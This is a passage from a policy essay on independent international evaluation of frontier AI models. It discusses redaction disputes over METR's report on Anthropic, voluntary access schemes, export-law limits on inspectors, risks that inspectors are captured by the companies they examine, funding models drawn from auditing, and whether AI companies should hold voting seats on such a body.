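An earlier review was formally less independent. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to disclose. Deeper access can make a report better informed but harder for others to verify.

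This soon led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish the information did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

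Byrne's distinction seems right, but the company might reasonably doubt that a group of politicians could keep such a secret. An international body with the chemical treaty's confidentiality rules would be a safer recipient. The company would still refuse if the body's access were voluntary.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic objection to private evidence, which is that other researchers can't examine the reasoning behind an evaluator's judgement. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is very young, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. When experts have no settled method, Cotra argues, even a trusted evaluator's private judgement is a poor basis for safety standards. The same objection applies to an independent international body, so the body would have to publish its methods in full and as much of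 the evidence as it could.

In all three embedded arrangements, the company has a large say over what stays secret. An international body could instead refer disputes over redactions to a small group of people with security training, chosen jointly by the company and the body. They would read the disputed passage and decide within a few weeks whether it should be removed. They should not be able to order the release of model weights, because the public would gain little from seeing them and the damage could be permanent.

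### Voluntary access and its limits

According to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the US government's voluntary scheme of June 2026 grew out of concern about cybersecurity. It aims to find software weaknesses before attackers do. Pillsbury, another law firm, says early access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider risk. OpenAI quickly promised to take part, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

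The detailed terms are harder to judge because the White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy may help companies trust the scheme, but other governments cannot tell whether a model that passed had faced a serious test.

Companies can also stop cooperating. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. In December, White still described the company's work with the institute as an important collaboration. Both accounts can be true, but an evaluator that must request access to each new model has a reason not to annoy the company.

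### What company leaders have asked governments to do

Some AI leaders say they want rules that nobody could opt out of. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

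The reason is the fourth risk in the table. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, so it wants a neutral body to check that the others have slowed too. The people making this argument for outside verification have a lot to lose if that body works badly.

Amodei and Altman made a similar argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do and to agree on common testing standards, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both men said governments had to set safeguards, but the American representative rejected new global structures at the same meeting.

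Neither the statement nor the testimony commits a company to admit an international inspector. The employees signed as individuals, and a chief executive risks little by asking for a body that the US government opposes. Common rules might also suit large developers, since a testing requirement that OpenAI could easily afford might keep a smaller competitor out of the market. But Amodei's company has given outsiders more access than any law required, which makes it harder to dismiss the requests as public relations.

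Conditional promises would be a simple way to test whether AI companies really object only to acting alone. Each company could sign a binding contract now to give an international evaluator the same access it gives METR once its main competitors do so too. A company with no other objection would have little reason to refuse.

### When the home government says no

Even a willing company may need permission from its government. In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended both entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. According to Nolan, the government did all this with few rules and little transparency.

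An international evaluator testing those models through a customer account would presumably have lost access along with everybody else, possibly in the middle of an investigation. If the faulty clinic model had been one of the two, the health minister could not have had anyone test it during those weeks.

Export law can block an inspection even when the model never leaves the building. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it to that person's country. A Brazilian inspector who examined a model's inner workings in San Francisco might therefore need an American export licence, and the company could break the law by helping the inspector without one. In China, the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

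A contract between the body and the company can't override either law, so governments would have to promise in the treaty to license inspections in advance and name the few grounds on which they could refuse. Under the chemical treaty, a member can reject individual inspectors when it receives the list of names, but it can't wait until an inspection to object. A similar rule for AI would let the United States turn down an inspector it suspected of spying without letting it stop an awkward investigation.

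Even the chemical treaty did not fully solve the problem. The American law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Frontier AI companies increasingly work for the military, so a similar exception would be easy to invoke. A government that used it should at least have to tell the body's other members.

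### How a helpful company can capture a body

Inspectors spend months in a company's offices, rely on its engineers to explain the system, and may hope for a job there. These ties lead to capture more often than bribes do. Anthropic compares the METR team it hosts to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of those banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to review its work. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too readily to the banks. Those examiners at least had legal authority, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

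Simple rules can help limit companies' influence. The body could move inspectors to a different company every two years and bar them for a time from working for a company they had inspected. It should also choose its own staff, whereas Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each employee who takes part. OpenAI can reasonably screen those people for security risks, but it might also reject someone for being a known critic. A company that objects to a staff member should have to give its reasons to the body, which would then decide.

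Payment matters at least as much. For its pilot, Transluce accepts nothing from OpenAI except the cost of compute and the use of equipment and a workspace. Accenture, by contrast, is a consulting company that will evaluate Anthropic's models, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. It may do excellent work, but a harsh report on Anthropic could put a large investment at risk.

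Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators.

Financial auditing suggests one way to limit companies' influence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to supervise auditors, funded by compulsory fees from public companies and securities firms. An AI body could likewise charge every frontier developer a fee based on its compute and assign the inspectors itself. No developer could then reward a friendly inspector or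 stop paying a critical one, though developers would still have a shared reason to lobby for lower fees.

### Should AI companies have seats?

The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, gives industry more formal power than almost any other international body does. Each member country sends four delegates to its annual conference, two from the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. Delegates vote individually, so an employers' delegate can vote against their own government. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes. If everyone votes, employers have a quarter, so they cannot block a convention alone.

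The system has given employers a reason to stay involved for over a century, but they can obstruct it. In 2012 the employers' group disputed whether one of the organisation's main conventions protects the right to strike, and the conference committee that reviews countries' conduct could not examine any individual cases that year. The argument continued until November 2023, when the organisation's governing body asked the International Court of Justice to settle it.

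An AI body would have trouble copying the balance between employers and workers. Trade unions existed in many countries long before 1919 and could choose delegates with a claim to speak for workers. Nobody has a similar claim to speak for everyone AI affects. The families of the children in the clinic case have little in common with a programmer who fears for her job. If companies filled their seats easily and the public's seats went to whichever groups could afford to send someone, the balance would be only nominal.

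Governments took the opposite approach to tobacco. The World Health Organization's (WHO) tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, requires its members to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. The industry has no seat and can't send observers to the members' meetings. In 2000, an expert committee used the companies' own documents to show that they had worked for years to undermine the WHO.

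Excluding the industry makes sense for tobacco because officials don't need a cigarette company's help to know what smoking does, and because cigarettes kill when people use them as intended. Neither is true of AI. A body that refused to talk to developers would know much less about frontier models, and most people hope to use the technology more safely rather than give it up. The tobacco case is still a warning about what an industry may do in private while it cooperates in public. If documents showed that AI companies had deliberately corrupted a body's research, the argument for excluding them would be much stronger.

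The AI for Good Global Commission, part of a UN effort led by the International Telecommunication Union, seats technology executives beside heads of state. This is useful because a president can question a company's head directly, who can promise something on the spot. But it also gives executives access to leaders that a health minister from a small country would struggle to get. And it presents the executives as partners in governing AI, which makes it more awkward for the same leaders to order an inspection of the executives' companies.

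The union itself has long used a more modest arrangement. Companies can join as paying members and help write technical standards, such as those for phone networks, but only governments vote on its treaties. This lets companies influence the questions they understand best without giving them a say in what governments are bound to do.

Supporters of seats for AI companies can point to the chemical treaty, where the industry's early involvement produced rules that factories could follow. Companies also have more influence over frontier AI than most governments do. Without an official role, they will lobby governments in private. A company that has voted for a rule will find it harder to attack that rule later.

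The chemical companies, however, got all this without a vote. They advised, took part in trials and lobbied, and governments made the decisions. AI companies need a hearing much more than they need a vote, and votes would be hard to distribute. Five American developers with a voting seat each could strengthen the United States wherever their interests matched its own. A single seat for the whole industry would probably go to a large company's representative, who might favour rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

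Giving companies a seat would also damage the body's reputation with the people it most needs to convince. Critics already question the UN AI Panel because a few of its members work for technology companies, even though that panel only writes reports. If an executive had voted on whether to publish the finding about the clinic model, the families would hardly trust it, even if the vote had not changed the outcome.

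It would probably be better to give companies a strong right to be heard but no vote. They could hold a minority of the seats on technical committees. Before the inspectors published a finding, the company concerned would have a short, fixed time to point out factual errors and secrets, and the body would publish the company's comments with the inspectors' reply. The company could appeal the finding to independent arbitrators. The public record of the inspectors' contacts with governments should also cover companies, so that a competitor or a patients' group could see who had been talking to the inspectors.
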